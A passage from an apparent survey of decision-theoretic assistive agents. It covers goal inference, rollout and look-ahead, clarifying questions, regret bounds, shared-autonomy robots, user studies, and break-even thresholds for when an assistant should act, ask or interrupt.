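Their other shortcut is *policy rollout*. The assistant repeatedly simulates taking one action and then letting the user finish the task alone, with the user's actions drawn from the user model. The average result estimates what that action is worth if the assistant helps only once. In the example with two equally likely goals, the user is three doors from either. Noop gives a total of −3. Opening a door towards the gold gives −2 if that is the goal and −5 if it isn't, for an average of −3.5. The totals are lower than before, but noop is still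 better by half an action.

In the cooking game, Fern and colleagues noticed that the assistant with rollout stepped in more readily than the one without it, which waited until one recipe was far more likely than the rest.

### Why the basic rule never asks

The QMDP heuristic assumes that the goal is uncertain now but will be known from the next turn on, whatever the assistant does. It therefore gives an action no extra value for revealing the goal.

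Suppose the assistant in the example can ask "gold or food?" and that answering takes the user 0.25 units of effort, a quarter of the effort of opening a door. Asking uses up the assistant's turn, so the user still opens the next door alone. Under the rule, asking therefore has a value of −1.25, compared with −1 for noop. The difference is the effort of answering, so noop would beat asking if answering took any effort at all.

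Looking one step ahead changes the result. After a noop and one more user action, the assistant will be 88% sure of the goal, and its best choice then has an average value of −0.36. This makes the noop worth −1.36. If the assistant asks the question instead, the answer will make it certain of the goal. Asking is therefore worth −1.25, and it is the better choice as long as the penalty for asking is less than 0.36.

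Fern and colleagues do this look-ahead by *sparse sampling*. For each action it might take, the assistant draws a goal from the posterior and a response from the user model, then updates the posterior as if it had seen that response. It repeats this for a chosen number of samples and steps, and applies the basic rule at the end. With five assistant actions and two samples for each, every extra step multiplies the work by ten. Looking ahead brought at most modest gains in their experiments. They expected a small amount of look-ahead to be enough to handle questions to the user, but they never gave the assistant any to ask.

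The omission often does little damage because users reveal their goals by working towards them. It matters more when an assistant takes requests in words and can ask about them. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, built on a language model, that decides before every reply whether to ask a question. It asks only if the expected reward of acting after an answer, minus a penalty for the user's effort in reading the question and replying, is larger than the expected reward of acting now. In a household planning test, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When the user could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, the assistant often calculated that asking first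 had no advantage. A language model played the user in these tests, so they don't show how much real people mind being asked.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) also weighs the benefit of a question against a penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. It measures the benefit by how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about the goal, which can overrate questions whose answers wouldn't change the assistant's next action. When gold and wood each have a probability of 0.47, asking which one the user wants would remove most of the uncertainty, but the assistant should open the north door next whatever the answer.

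### Why not solve the problem exactly?

In principle, the assistant could plan for every way the episode might go, including everything it might learn along the way. Such a plan needs an action for each possible sequence of user actions, and if the user has nine actions to choose from at each step, there are about 3.5 billion sequences of length ten.

Fern and colleagues show that probably no method can avoid this growth in general. They prove that deciding whether any assistant policy reaches a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and nobody knows a method for solving one whose running time grows only polynomially.

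The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance task. In the puzzle, two players take turns setting the variables of a formula to true or false, and the question is whether the second player can always make the formula true. In the assistance task, the user plays first and chooses by flipping coins, and the assistant plays second. The goal is to make one particular clause of the formula true, but the assistant doesn't know which. It earns a reward of 1 if that clause ends up true. Its expected reward can be 1 only if it can make every clause true however the coins land, so a method for solving the assistance task would also solve the puzzle. The result holds even when every action has a predictable effect, because all the randomness comes from the user's coin flips.

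A user who chooses actions by flipping coins reveals nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological", and people fetching gold or looking for a folder behave very differently. The result means that a designer should not expect an exact method that works for every task and has to look for approximations that suit the particular users and tasks. General-purpose solvers for partially observable MDPs exist, but Fern and colleagues found them too slow for an assistant whose model of the user keeps changing.

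### When the user can ignore bad help

A simple rule can come with a guarantee if the task is restricted enough. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) defines a *helper-action MDP*, in which the assistant has one helper action for each user action. In the grid, the helper action for going north is opening the north door. Each state and goal has a set of *acceptable* actions, which the user considers equally good. If the assistant has just prepared an acceptable action, the user always takes it and earns a bonus of 1. Otherwise, the user loses nothing and takes one of the acceptable actions instead.

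The definition excludes users who act without regard to their goal, users who pass up useful help, and help that does harm. The folder shortcuts and the doors in the original grid fit it fairly well if we ignore the attention it takes to look at a wrong offer. Even with these exclusions, finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete when the environment is random.

An assistant that knew the goal would earn the bonus at every step, so the regret of any other assistant is the number of offers that the user refuses. To keep regret low, Fern and Tadepalli use a rule even simpler than the QMDP heuristic. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the user has done so far. For each action, it adds up the starting probabilities of the listed goals for which that action is acceptable, and it offers the action with the largest sum.

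Each refusal then removes at least half of the remaining probability. Let $m$ be the total starting probability of the goals still on the list, and let $p$ be the part of $m$ from goals for which the offered action is acceptable. The user refuses and does something else, which is acceptable for goals with total probability $q$. Since the assistant offered the action with the largest sum, $q$ is at most $p$.

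After the refusal, the assistant can rule out every goal counted in $p$, because a user with any of those goals would have accepted. At most $m - p$ goals remain. The remaining goals must also be among those counted in $q$, so there are at most $q$ of them. If $p$ is at least half of $m$, then $m - p$ is at most half of $m$. If $p$ is less than half of $m$, then so is $q$. In both cases, at most $m/2$ goals remain.

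The list starts with a total probability of 1, so after $n$ refusals at most $2^{-n}$ is left. The user's real goal $g$ is always on the list, which means that its starting probability $I_G(g)$ cannot be more than $2^{-n}$. Rearranging gives

$$n \le \log_2 \frac{1}{I_G(g)}$$

Averaging the right-hand side over all goals gives the *entropy* of the goal distribution, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits:

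$$\mathbb{E}[n] \le \sum_g I_G(g) \log_2 \frac{1}{I_G(g)} = H(I_G)$$

With 16 equally likely goals, the user refuses at most four offers, however long the episode lasts. If the user wants one of the 16 half the time, and the other half is split evenly among the remaining 15, the entropy is 2.95 bits, so the user refuses fewer than three offers on average. When the user wants the most likely goal, they refuse at most one offer.

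No assistant could do very much better in every task. Suppose each folder in a tree contains two others, and the user is equally likely to want any of the 16 folders at the bottom, four levels down. At each level the user goes left or right with equal probability, and earlier choices don't help predict which. On average, any assistant will be wrong half the time, or twice per search. Fern and Tadepalli leave open whether some tasks force more mistakes than this, up to the limit of four.

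In that tree, the simple rule is optimal. Fern and colleagues prove this for every helper-action MDP in which the user has only one acceptable action for each state and goal. In such an MDP, the user does the same thing whatever the assistant offers, so the assistant learns the same amount from any offer and should make the one most likely to succeed.

### What the guarantee requires

The assistant may not know how often the user wants each thing. If it uses an estimate $I'_G$ instead of the true distribution, the same proof limits the refusals in an episode to $\log_2 (1/I'_G(g))$. On average, that comes to

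$$\mathbb{E}[n] \le H(I_G) + \mathrm{KL}(I_G \,\|\, I'_G)$$

The extra term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the estimate is correct and grows as the estimate gets worse. If the assistant has no information about the favourite folder and treats all 16 as equally likely, the term is 1.05 and the limit rises from 2.95 to 4. A serious underestimate is worse. If the assistant gives a folder a probability of 1/1,024, the user may have to refuse ten offers when looking for it, and if the probability is zero, there is no limit on the number of refusals.

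Of the two things a new assistant lacks on the first day, it can therefore do without $I_G$, but it still needs the user's policy, because the proof assumes that the acceptable actions for each goal are known. For example, the user who habitually climbs to the top of the folder tree before every search will click up from Presentations even when they want Part1, which is one click away. An assistant that considers clicking up acceptable only for goals outside Presentations will immediately remove Part1 from its list. Since it never puts a goal back, the proof no longer limits how many of its later offers the user will refuse. If the user's actions rule out every goal on the list, the rule has no goals left to compare.

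The Boltzmann policy does not satisfy the requirement either, because it gives every action some probability under every goal. No action ever rules out a goal, so the halving argument does not apply. The practical assistants that Fern and colleagues tested used the QMDP heuristic or rollout with a full posterior, in which a stray click lowers a goal's probability without removing it. That makes them more tolerant of odd users than the simple rule, but it also means the theorem does not cover them. Fern and Tadepalli left errors other than a wrong goal distribution for later work, and the 2014 article still has no bound for a wrong user model.

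### Shared control of robots

The choice between helping now and waiting for certainty also arises when a person steers a robot arm and the robot adds movements of its own. Many such systems follow a *predict-then-act* scheme, in which the robot assists only once it can predict a single goal with high confidence. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues object in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* that this may not be possible until the user has almost reached the goal and needs little help. If two cups stand side by side at the far end of a table, the robot cannot tell which one the user wants, but it can already move the arm toward them.

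Their robot therefore uses *hindsight optimisation*, another name for the QMDP heuristic. It works out the best course of action for each goal as if it had known that goal all along, then chooses the movement with the best average value over all goals. As a result, it never moves just to find out what the user wants. This is less of a drawback in shared control than elsewhere, because the user keeps steering and every command is fresh evidence of the goal. University of Colorado Boulder's *Shared Autonomy for Teleoperation* describes a project in which Connor Brooks and Dan Szafir added active learning to a robot's movement planning so that the operator's next commands would reveal more about the goal.

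Javdani and colleagues tested their method, which helps towards several goals at once, in three user studies. Ten people steered a robot arm to grasp objects, and 23 used one to pick up food in a feeding task. The method reached goals faster than predict-then-act and needed less input from the user. However, participants felt less in control, which matters for someone who will use such an arm every day. In the third study, 28 people wrapped gifts next to a robot that had its own part of the job. With this method, they spent less time waiting for the robot and collided with it less often than with predict-then-act, but the joint work went more slowly.

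Later work supports using the whole posterior, especially when the goal is unclear. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) trains a robot's policy on the full distribution over goals and compares it with methods that first pick the most likely goal. When uncertainty was high, the policy trained on the full distribution had 23% better completion times. The paper's analysis also finds that the robot should help less as uncertainty about the goal grows, much as noop is the best action in the grid when gold and food are equally likely.

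In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes possible goals for the scene and revises the list as the user works, while the robot updates the goals' probabilities from the user's commands. The robot helps only towards the most likely goal, but the user keeps partial control throughout and gets full control back when no goal fits the commands. CASPER, the most similar earlier system, instead settles on one goal, confirms it, and then carries out the whole action by itself. In a study with 12 people, Fu and colleagues' method reduced the time users spent steering.

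## How much did the first assistants built this way help people?

Fern and colleagues tested their assistants on people playing two computer games and on a log of real folder searches. Twelve computer science graduate students at Oregon State University played the games in a single session. No one played without an assistant. Fern and colleagues measured the benefit by comparing the number of actions the students took with help to the fewest actions a person working alone would need for each task. Any extra actions a student took by straying from the best route counted against the assistant, so the measured savings are, if anything, too low.

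### Opening doors

At the start of each trial in the grid of rooms, the program chose an object at random and showed it to the student but not to the assistant. After each action by the student, the assistant could open a door, which closed one step later. The student could go through that door or open a different one. Once the student had picked up the object, the assistant used the student's route to correct its user model.

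The program also chose at random between two versions of the assistant. One calculated the value of each door from the starting model and kept those values however the student behaved. The other used rollout with the corrected model. In the trials with rollout, the shortest routes had 750 doors in total, and the students opened 339 doors themselves. In the trials with fixed values, the totals were 882 and 435. The average savings were 55% with rollout and 51% with fixed values.

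An assistant that always knew the goal would have saved 78% rather than everything, because the student had to open the first door before the assistant had a turn. If that door accounts for the other 22%, an average trial had about 4.5 doors, and the results are as follows.

| Assistant | Doors the user opened per trial |
|---|---|
| None (calculated) | 4.5 |
| Opens doors at random | 3.4 |
| Fixed values from the starting model | 2.2 |
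| Rollout with the corrected model | 2.1 |
| Knows the goal | 1.0 |

After the first door, the students opened only about one more per trial. This is close to what one would expect from the theory of helper actions. Three equally likely goals have an entropy of 1.58 bits, so a user whose acceptable actions are known would refuse at most 1.6 offers on average. The theorem doesn't cover the assistants in this game, but they stayed within its limit.

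The 55% saving with rollout counts only opening doors, which was the only action with a negative reward. The students also had to walk through the doors, and the assistant could not do that for them. Counting each step through a door as an action would reduce the saving to about 27%.

The assistant still saved students about half of the doors when they didn't take the shortest route. In a survey afterwards, the students mentioned that they liked this tolerance, which a starting model that allows for stray steps should provide.

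### Cooking

In the kitchen game, the student had to prepare one of eight dishes. Two shelves held three ingredients each, and only one shelf could be open at a time. The student fetched ingredients, poured them into a bowl, and mixed, heated or baked them. The student could fetch the ingredients for a recipe in any order, but had to mix them before heating them.

The assistant could do all of this except pour ingredients or put them back. Fern and colleagues did not let it pour because pouring cannot be undone. It could take several actions in a row before ending its turn by choosing noop. This made it more powerful than the assistant in the grid, which took one action per turn, and harder to ignore. In the grid, a student could ignore an open door, but in the kitchen the student had to continue from whatever state the assistant left.

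With rollout, the students took 1,175 actions, while the most efficient unaided cook would have taken 3,188. Without rollout, they took 1,458, compared with 3,175 for the unaided cook. The average savings were 64% with rollout and 54% without it. The version with rollout stepped in sooner, so in this game the assistant that intervened earlier was also more useful, even though the students could not ignore its mistakes.

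Pouring had no negative reward in this game, so the measure of effort again left out something that only the user could do, as it had in the grid. The percentages therefore probably overstate how helpful the assistant felt to the user.

### Looking further ahead

Fern and colleagues tested look-ahead by sparse sampling on simulated users to spare the students. The simulated users followed policies learned from the students' recorded actions. The table shows the average share of actions saved and the computing time for each of the assistant's actions.

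| Method | Grid: saved | Grid: seconds | Kitchen: saved | Kitchen: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout alone | 54.3% | 0.03 | 63.8% | 0.01 |
| Shorter look-ahead, one sample | 58.8% | 0.10 | 62.8% | 0.05 |
| Shorter look-ahead, two samples | 59.7% | 0.35 | 64.6% | 0.19 |
| Longer look-ahead, one sample | 60.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.17 |
| Longer look-ahead, two samples | 62.3% | 2.61 | 64.5% | 1.00 |

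In the grid, the most thorough search saved eight percentage points more than rollout alone but took about 84 times as long. People wouldn't wait 2.6 seconds for a door they could open with one action, though a faster computer would fix the delay. In the kitchen, looking ahead made no significant difference.

Even the gain in the grid is probably larger than it would be with real people. The simulated users chose their actions from the same policy that the assistant used to predict their responses, so its user model was exactly right. With a real person, each further step of the search would rely on predictions that are sometimes wrong.

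### Finding folders

For the folder task, Fern and colleagues replayed the 810 logged requests to open or save a file. The log recorded which folder the user had wanted each time, but not how the user would have reacted to different suggestions, so they simulated those reactions. The simulated user accepted a suggested folder whenever it shortened the route and otherwise navigated there manually by the best route.

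The original FolderPredictor made three suggestions once, when the dialog box opened, while the new assistant revised them after every click. For instance, if the user ignored the suggestions and opened a course folder, the assistant could suggest three folders inside it.

In their first report on this test, Fern and colleagues found that revising the suggestions eliminated the worst searches, and no request took more than six clicks. However, the older program opened the right folder straight away more often. It had fewer folders to choose from and, unlike the new assistant, based its prediction on the user's current task.

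The version in the 2014 article combines the two approaches. It gives each folder $f$ the probability

$$P(f) = \mu_0 P_0(f) + (1-\mu_0)P_l(f)$$

Here $P_0$ is the probability according to the original program, and $P_l$ is 1/226 for every folder. The weight $\mu_0$ is the share of visits so far that were to a folder the user had already opened.

Suppose that four of the user's first ten visits were return visits, so $\mu_0$ is 0.4. A folder the user has never opened, which the original program gives a probability of zero, then gets 0.6/226, or 0.0027. A folder to which the original program gives a probability of one half gets 0.20. Later, when 90 out of 100 visits have been return visits, the same two folders get 0.0004 and 0.45. The assistant thus spreads probability more widely while the user is still exploring and relies more on habit once the user has formed some. Like the Laplace correction,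 the formula prevents zero probabilities, but the user's behaviour determines how much weight the unopened folders get.

Fern and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together. The numbers are the average clicks per request.

| | Suggestions made once | Suggestions revised after each click |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar folders only | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| All folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

The original program is at the top left and the complete new assistant at the bottom right. Revising the suggestions saves 0.03 clicks by itself and considering all folders saves 0.05, but together they save 0.14, probably because each change makes up for a weakness in the other. With 226 candidates, a first guess at a new folder is very unlikely to be right, but the user's first click or two shows which part of the hierarchy to look in. An assistant that considers only familiar folders can't suggest a new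 one even with that evidence.

The improvement is small in absolute terms, saving about 112 clicks over all 810 requests, or one for every seven. Most of the benefit had already come from the original program, which learned the user's habits by counting. The Windows default took an average of 2.6 clicks in the evaluation by Bao and colleagues, and the original program roughly halved that.

Counting clicks also leaves out the effort of reading. A real user has to read three new suggestions after every click to benefit from them, and someone who knows the way may find it quicker to ignore them. The simulated user noticed every useful shortcut immediately and without effort.

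### How much of this was due to the starting model?

The kitchen game provides the clearest evidence for the starting model. According to the 2014 article, the assistant never corrected its model to fit individual students in this game, so the 54% and 64% savings in work came from the assumption that people cook sensibly.

It is less clear that the Boltzmann policy produced the benefit. The kitchen had about 140,000 states, and in their first report on the folder test Fern and colleagues wrote that solving the user's side of the task had not been feasible. In one of their experiments, they instead wrote the user's best policy as a set of rules. They gave cooking as an example, since there are only a few efficient ways to make a given dish. If the kitchen assistant got its starting model this way, the model came from a person who knew the recipes rather than from planning. Both methods assume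 near-rational behaviour, but someone has to write new rules by hand for each new task.

The assistant did update its model in the grid, so the results there should show what the corrections add. Fern and colleagues suggest that rollout did slightly better than fixed values because it used the corrected model. But the difference was only four percentage points, with a margin of about five on each result. Rollout also did better in the kitchen, by ten points, although neither version learned anything there. Something about rollout itself may therefore explain the difference in the grid too.

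There was also little data to learn from. At 4.5 doors per trial, the totals work out to about 30 trials per student, or ten for each of three objects.

None of the tests compared the starting model with the obvious alternative, an assistant that knows the task but learns the user's policy only by counting. The assistant that opens doors at random can't serve as that comparison, because it ignores the layout and never improves. With ten trips per object, a counting assistant would probably have done badly in the grid, but a designer would want to know how badly, and how soon it would have caught up. The published totals also don't separate early trials from late ones, so they show only that the assistants helped over a whole session. The claim that they helped immediately depends on the report that the starting model worked well.

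Other features of the tests favoured the assistant. The program assigned the students their goals, so they did not change their minds. In the grid, the program chose the objects at random, so the assumption that all goals were equally likely was exactly right. Computer science students looking at a small map also plan about as rationally as any users do. In the folder test, the user was a program designed to behave almost optimally, so the test could not show whether real users do.

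The folder test shows how the two kinds of knowledge can work together. The probabilities of the goals came largely from the original program's counts, and the predictions of the user's clicks came from assuming that the user behaves near-rationally. This division seems sensible. No planning algorithm could work out how often someone wants a folder, because that depends on habit, but the route to the folder follows from the folder tree.

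### Sharing what the assistant learns across tasks

In all three tests, the assistant treated every goal as a separate problem, so it learned nothing from ten trips to the gold about how the same person would fetch wood. *Exploiting prior knowledge in Intelligent Assistants* (Natarajan, Tadepalli and Fern, 2008) addressed this by giving the assistant a description of how tasks are built from smaller ones.

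One everyday example is a researcher submitting a paper. The work divides into writing the abstract and main text, running experiments, compiling the results and sending everything in. The researcher follows the same process for any conference, so an assistant that has watched one submission should be able to help with the next, even if the conference is new to it. It can also learn what generally influences the researcher's choices, such as how a close deadline affects whether they run more experiments or start writing.

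The formal version is a *task hierarchy* whose tasks have blanks to fill in. In Natarajan and colleagues' example game, the user either gathers a resource or attacks an enemy. To gather, the user collects a resource $R$ and deposits it in a store $S$. Collecting involves going to a location $L$ and picking up $R$, and going somewhere involves moving and opening doors. Conditions link the blanks, so $L$ has to be where $R$ is, and $S$ has to be the right type of store for $R$.

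This speeds up learning in two ways. In a *relational* model, rules apply to kinds of objects, so one set of probabilities covers every resource. If a user makes ten trips each for gold, wood and food, a relational model has thirty examples of gathering, while a model with separate probabilities has only ten for each resource. The *hierarchical* part lets tasks share steps. Collecting and depositing both involve going to a location, so those thirty trips contain sixty examples of it. The hierarchy also breaks a long task into short ones, so the assistant can help the user reach the next location before it has inferred the purpose of the whole trip.

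The assistant infers what the user is doing by turning the hierarchy into a *dynamic Bayesian network*. This model links the user's task and subtasks at each moment to those at the next, and to the actions the assistant observes. The assistant estimates the probabilities in the network from the user's behaviour, then chooses its own action by rollout, as before.

Natarajan and colleagues compared four models in simulations of two small artificial tasks:

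| | One level of goals | Hierarchy of subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate probabilities for each object** | least useful help | better |
| **Probabilities shared across similar objects** | better | most useful help |

Both features significantly sped up learning. An Oregon State University thesis, *Effective decision-theoretic assistance through relational hierarchical models*, reached the same conclusion and applied the combined model to recognising people's activities in a real setting.

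The ranking in the simulations holds only if the built-in knowledge matches the user's behaviour. When it doesn't, sharing observations across resources can mislead the assistant. Suppose a user always takes wood to the nearest store and gold to the furthest, but the assistant assumes that people choose stores in the same way for every resource. After ten trips with each resource, it will give both stores a probability of one half, whatever the user is carrying. Separate counts for each resource would have shown both habits. Unlike a wrong starting model, this mistake doesn't fade with more trips, because it comes from how the assistant pools its observations.

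The combined model is also harder to compute with. Natarajan and colleagues built a network that spelled out every object and every step. They considered this acceptable for many tasks but computationally demanding for others. Someone also has to write the hierarchy, which requires knowing how users divide up their work.

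## When does wrong help cost more than no help?

In the grid of rooms, the user could ignore a wrongly opened door, so the assistant risked nothing by guessing. Most mistakes leave the user worse off, and the more harm a mistake would do, the surer the assistant should be before it acts.

Suppose that right help saves the user $b$ actions compared with no help, and that wrong help costs $c$ extra actions. If the assistant is right with probability $p$, its help saves on average

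$$p\,b - (1-p)\,c$$

Doing nothing saves zero, so the assistant should help only if this number is positive, which means

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

Suppose an assistant can open a folder for the user, which saves three clicks if it is the right one. If the user needs one click to get back out of a wrong folder, the break-even probability is 1/(3+1), or 25%, so the assistant can be wrong more often than right and still save clicks overall. If the assistant also saves the user's file in that folder, and finding and moving a misplaced file takes nine clicks, the break-even probability rises to 9/(3+9), or 75%. The two-thirds threshold for doors that take two actions to shut follows from the same formula, with $b = 1$ and $c = 2$. The rule is in effect the QMDP heuristic applied to a choice between one kind of help and none.

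### Acting too soon

A new assistant gets $p$ from its starting model. If $K$ is too high for this user, $p$ will often be too high as well.

In a larger grid, the gold and the food lie further away in the same directions as before. Right help saves the user three actions and wrong help adds nine. The user takes one step north. An assistant with $K = 1$ gives gold a probability of 88%, which is above the break-even point of 75%, so it helps towards the gold and expects to save 1.6 actions. But if this user wanders more than most people and really acts with $K = 0.5$, gold is the goal only 73% of the time, and the help adds 0.2 actions on average. With the correct $K$, the assistant would have reached 88% only after two steps towards the gold, so the overconfident model makes it help one step too soon.

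If wrong help wasted one action instead of nine, the same error would do no harm, because 73% and 88% are both far above the 25% threshold. Overconfidence matters when the threshold lies between the assistant's estimate and the true probability. A designer can check for overconfidence by recording the assistant's predictions without letting it act. If goals with an estimated probability of 88% turn out to be right 73% of the time, $K$ is too high.

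### Waiting for one more observation

When $p$ passes the threshold, helping now is better than never helping. The assistant could also wait for the user's next action before deciding. Waiting prevents some mistakes, but the user does part of the work in the meantime.

Suppose that $K = 1$ is correct for this user and that help saves three actions if it comes now, or two if it comes a step later. After the first step north, there is a 79% chance that the next step will also lead towards the gold, which would raise the probability of gold to 0.98. Otherwise the probability returns to 0.5. The table shows the average saving if the assistant helps now, and if it waits one step and then either helps or gives up.

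| Cost of wrong help | Break-even probability | Help now | Wait one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2.52 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 75% | 1.57 | 1.42 |
| 15 | 83% | 0.85 | 1.34 |

In the last row, the assistant is sure enough to act under the break-even rule, but it would do better to wait. Waiting becomes better when wrong help sets the user back about 10.4 actions, or fewer if the user is harder to predict. For the harder-to-predict user with $K = 0.5$, when wrong help sets them back nine actions, helping at once loses 0.2 actions and waiting gains 0.4.

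### Asking first

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derives the break-even rule for LookOut, a program that added automatic scheduling to Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. It could then find the date and time in the message and fill in the appointment.

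Horvitz gives a utility to each of four outcomes: the program acts or does nothing, and the user either wants the service or doesn't. The difference between acting and doing nothing is $b$ when the user wants the service. When the user doesn't want it, the difference is $c$ in the other direction. He then adds the option of asking the user first. Suppose that answering a question takes an effort of $q$ and that the program then always does the right thing. Asking has an average value of $pb - q$, which makes it the best choice when

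$$\frac{q}{b} < p < 1 - \frac{q}{c}$$

The program should do nothing below this range and act without asking above it. With $b = 3$, $c = 9$ and $q = 0.5$, it should ask when its confidence is between 17% and 94%. A program that could not ask would do nothing up to 75% and then act. Being able to ask therefore lets the program help in more cases while acting on its own in fewer. If wrong help wastes only one action, the range shrinks to between 17% and 50%. Asking is never the best choice if $q$ is more than $bc/(b+c)$, which is 2.25 actions in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

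The thresholds also depend on the situation. An unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before opening it. A large screen lowers the threshold because the window covers less of the user's work. The threshold is also lower when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if the program fails to help.

LookOut's design also made its mistakes less disruptive. If it couldn't identify an exact time in the message, it showed the relevant day, week or month, and even a wrong guess usually left the user near the right place in the calendar. A question disappeared by itself if the user ignored it. Horvitz also recorded how long several people spent reading a message before they turned to scheduling. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offers accordingly.

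LookOut came with a starting model trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, and continued to learn from its user's behaviour. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz explains how the program worked but does not report measuring whether it saved anyone time.

Maes and Kozierok had earlier called their two thresholds "tell-me" and "do-it". Users set both separately for each kind of action, so they could require more confidence for actions that were harder to reverse. The program's confidence was a score based on how closely the current situation resembled past ones and how consistently the user had acted in them. Because this score was not a probability, users couldn't calculate the thresholds from $b$ and $c$, but they could choose sensible ones by looking at the scores of earlier right and wrong predictions.

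This score was low when the program had few similar examples, even if they all agreed, so a new program usually offered no prediction. An assistant with a Boltzmann starting model doesn't have that protection and can be 88% confident after a new user's first step. In tests with simulated users, seven calendar programs learned to make mostly correct predictions. Confidence was high for most of the correct predictions and low for almost all the wrong ones, so a threshold could largely separate them.

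### What belongs in the cost

The user has to read a suggestion whether it is right or wrong. If reading takes an effort of $r$, the break-even probability becomes $(c+r)/(b+c)$. If a wrong suggestion does no other harm, $c$ is zero and the formula reduces to $r/b$. For example, if reading takes as much effort as 0.3 clicks and a correct suggestion saves three clicks, the suggestion is worth showing when it is at least 10% likely to be right. If a correct suggestion saves only half a click, the threshold rises to 60%.

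Users may not notice when help slows them down. *Who's Asking For Help?* (Hui and Boutilier, 2006) reports a pilot study in which four people copied sentences on an unfamiliar keyboard layout while a program offered to complete their words. Three of them liked constant suggestions best, occasional suggestions second and no suggestions least. Yet typing was fastest with no suggestions and slowest with constant ones. Four people are too few to settle the matter, and software delays slowed one version of the program. Still, the study gives a reason not to judge an assistant only by the keystrokes it saves or by how much people like it.

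An interruption is much worse for some people than for others. Hui and Boutilier simulated 36 types of user, who differed in how much they needed help, how independent they were, and how easily they became frustrated or distracted. The table shows the average reward per step for three of these types. The adaptive program inferred the user's type from their behaviour and made a suggestion only when it predicted a benefit.

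| Simulated user | Always suggest | Adapt to the user | Never suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent and in need of help | 1.64 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Independent | −10.29 | −2.15 | 0 |
| Independent and easily frustrated | −10.89 | −1.89 | 0 |

Adapting avoided most of the harm, but the two independent users would have been better off with no help at all. The program had to annoy them a little to find out that they didn't want help. It needed between 20 and 150 words of input to identify a user's type. Hui and Boutilier chose the rewards and penalties themselves, so the simulation shows how the harm from wrong help differs between users, but not how annoyed real people would be.

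The effort of undoing a mistake is easier to count, but some mistakes can't be undone. If correct help saves three actions and an irreversible mistake is as bad as 300 wasted actions, the assistant has to be about 99% sure it is right before it acts. Few starting models are accurate enough to tell 99% from 95%, so it is usually more sensible to forbid the assistant from taking the action at all, as Fern and colleagues did with pouring in the kitchen game.

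A mistake can also make the user turn the assistant off for good. Suppose a wrong suggestion wastes one click, and one mistake in fifty makes the user do this. If the assistant would otherwise have saved another 400 clicks, each mistake loses a further 400/50, or eight, clicks on average. That raises $c$ from 1 to 9, and the break-even probability for help that saves three clicks from 25% to 75%.

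This loss is probably largest at the beginning, when all the future benefit is still at stake and the user has seen no successes to weigh against a failure. A new assistant should therefore start with high thresholds for offering help and lower them as it proves reliable. While it stays quiet, it can still improve its user model by watching what the user does. But it learns less about which offers the user welcomes, and a user has little reason to keep an assistant that never helps.

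### Learning when to speak

Many newer assistants run all day and have to decide when to start a conversation. *Preference-Driven Online Adaptation for Personalized Interaction Initiation in Proactive AI Assistants* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a program for this on 32 simulated users over 14 days. Every two and a half minutes of simulated time, the program saw what the user was doing and chose whether to speak. A language model had marked in advance which moments were right for speaking, based on a description of each user's preferences. It marked only 1,814 of the 160,632 moments, or 1.1%.

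The program learns mostly by counting. For each half-hour of the day and each stage of an activity, it counts how often speaking would have been welcome. It then adds 2.5 pseudo-counts, divided according to how often this user welcomes interruptions in general. For instance, suppose a user welcomes an interruption 1% of the time overall, but both times the program has observed a particular situation, speaking was welcome. The estimate for that situation is

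$$\frac{2 + 2.5 \times 0.01}{2 + 2.5} = 0.45$$

The program makes a second estimate from similar activities and combines it with the first, giving more weight to the estimate based on more data. It offers help when the combined score passes a threshold, which it adjusts as feedback arrives.

The method caught 41% of the right moments to help, and 25% of its interruptions were welcome. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures on a scale from 0 to 100, was 30.5. The best competing method, in which a language model writes itself notes about past mistakes, scored 10.7, and only 7% of its interruptions were welcome.

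By the break-even rule, if a quarter of interruptions are welcome, speaking is worthwhile on average only when a welcome interruption does at least three times as much good as an unwelcome one does harm. At 7%, it has to do about 13 times as much. A reminder to leave for the airport might be that useful, but a comment on the user's lunch probably wouldn't be. The program doesn't make this comparison, because it sets its threshold to raise the F1 score, which doesn't measure how much harm an interruption does.

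The program did much worse in the first days than on average. During days 1 to 3, only 5.6% of the right moments passed the threshold, compared with 53% in the second week. The program also interrupted less at first, speaking at 0.5% of the wrong moments instead of 2%. But wrong moments are much more common than right ones, so only about one in nine of its early interruptions was welcome, assuming the right moments were spread evenly over the two weeks.

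Real users would also give the program less feedback to learn from. In the main test, it received feedback after every decision, including whether it had been right to stay silent. With only a quarter of that feedback, its F1 score fell to 13.4.

In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve an assistant's first days with a user by training a small language model in advance. They used another language model to simulate a week in the lives of 1,000 people and recorded how each simulated person reacted to an assistant's offers. Each training example included the preferences that mattered in that case, such as timing or how much the assistant should do on its own. In simulated tests, training raised the share of correct decisions to speak or stay silent from 14% to 82%, before any adaptation to the individual user.

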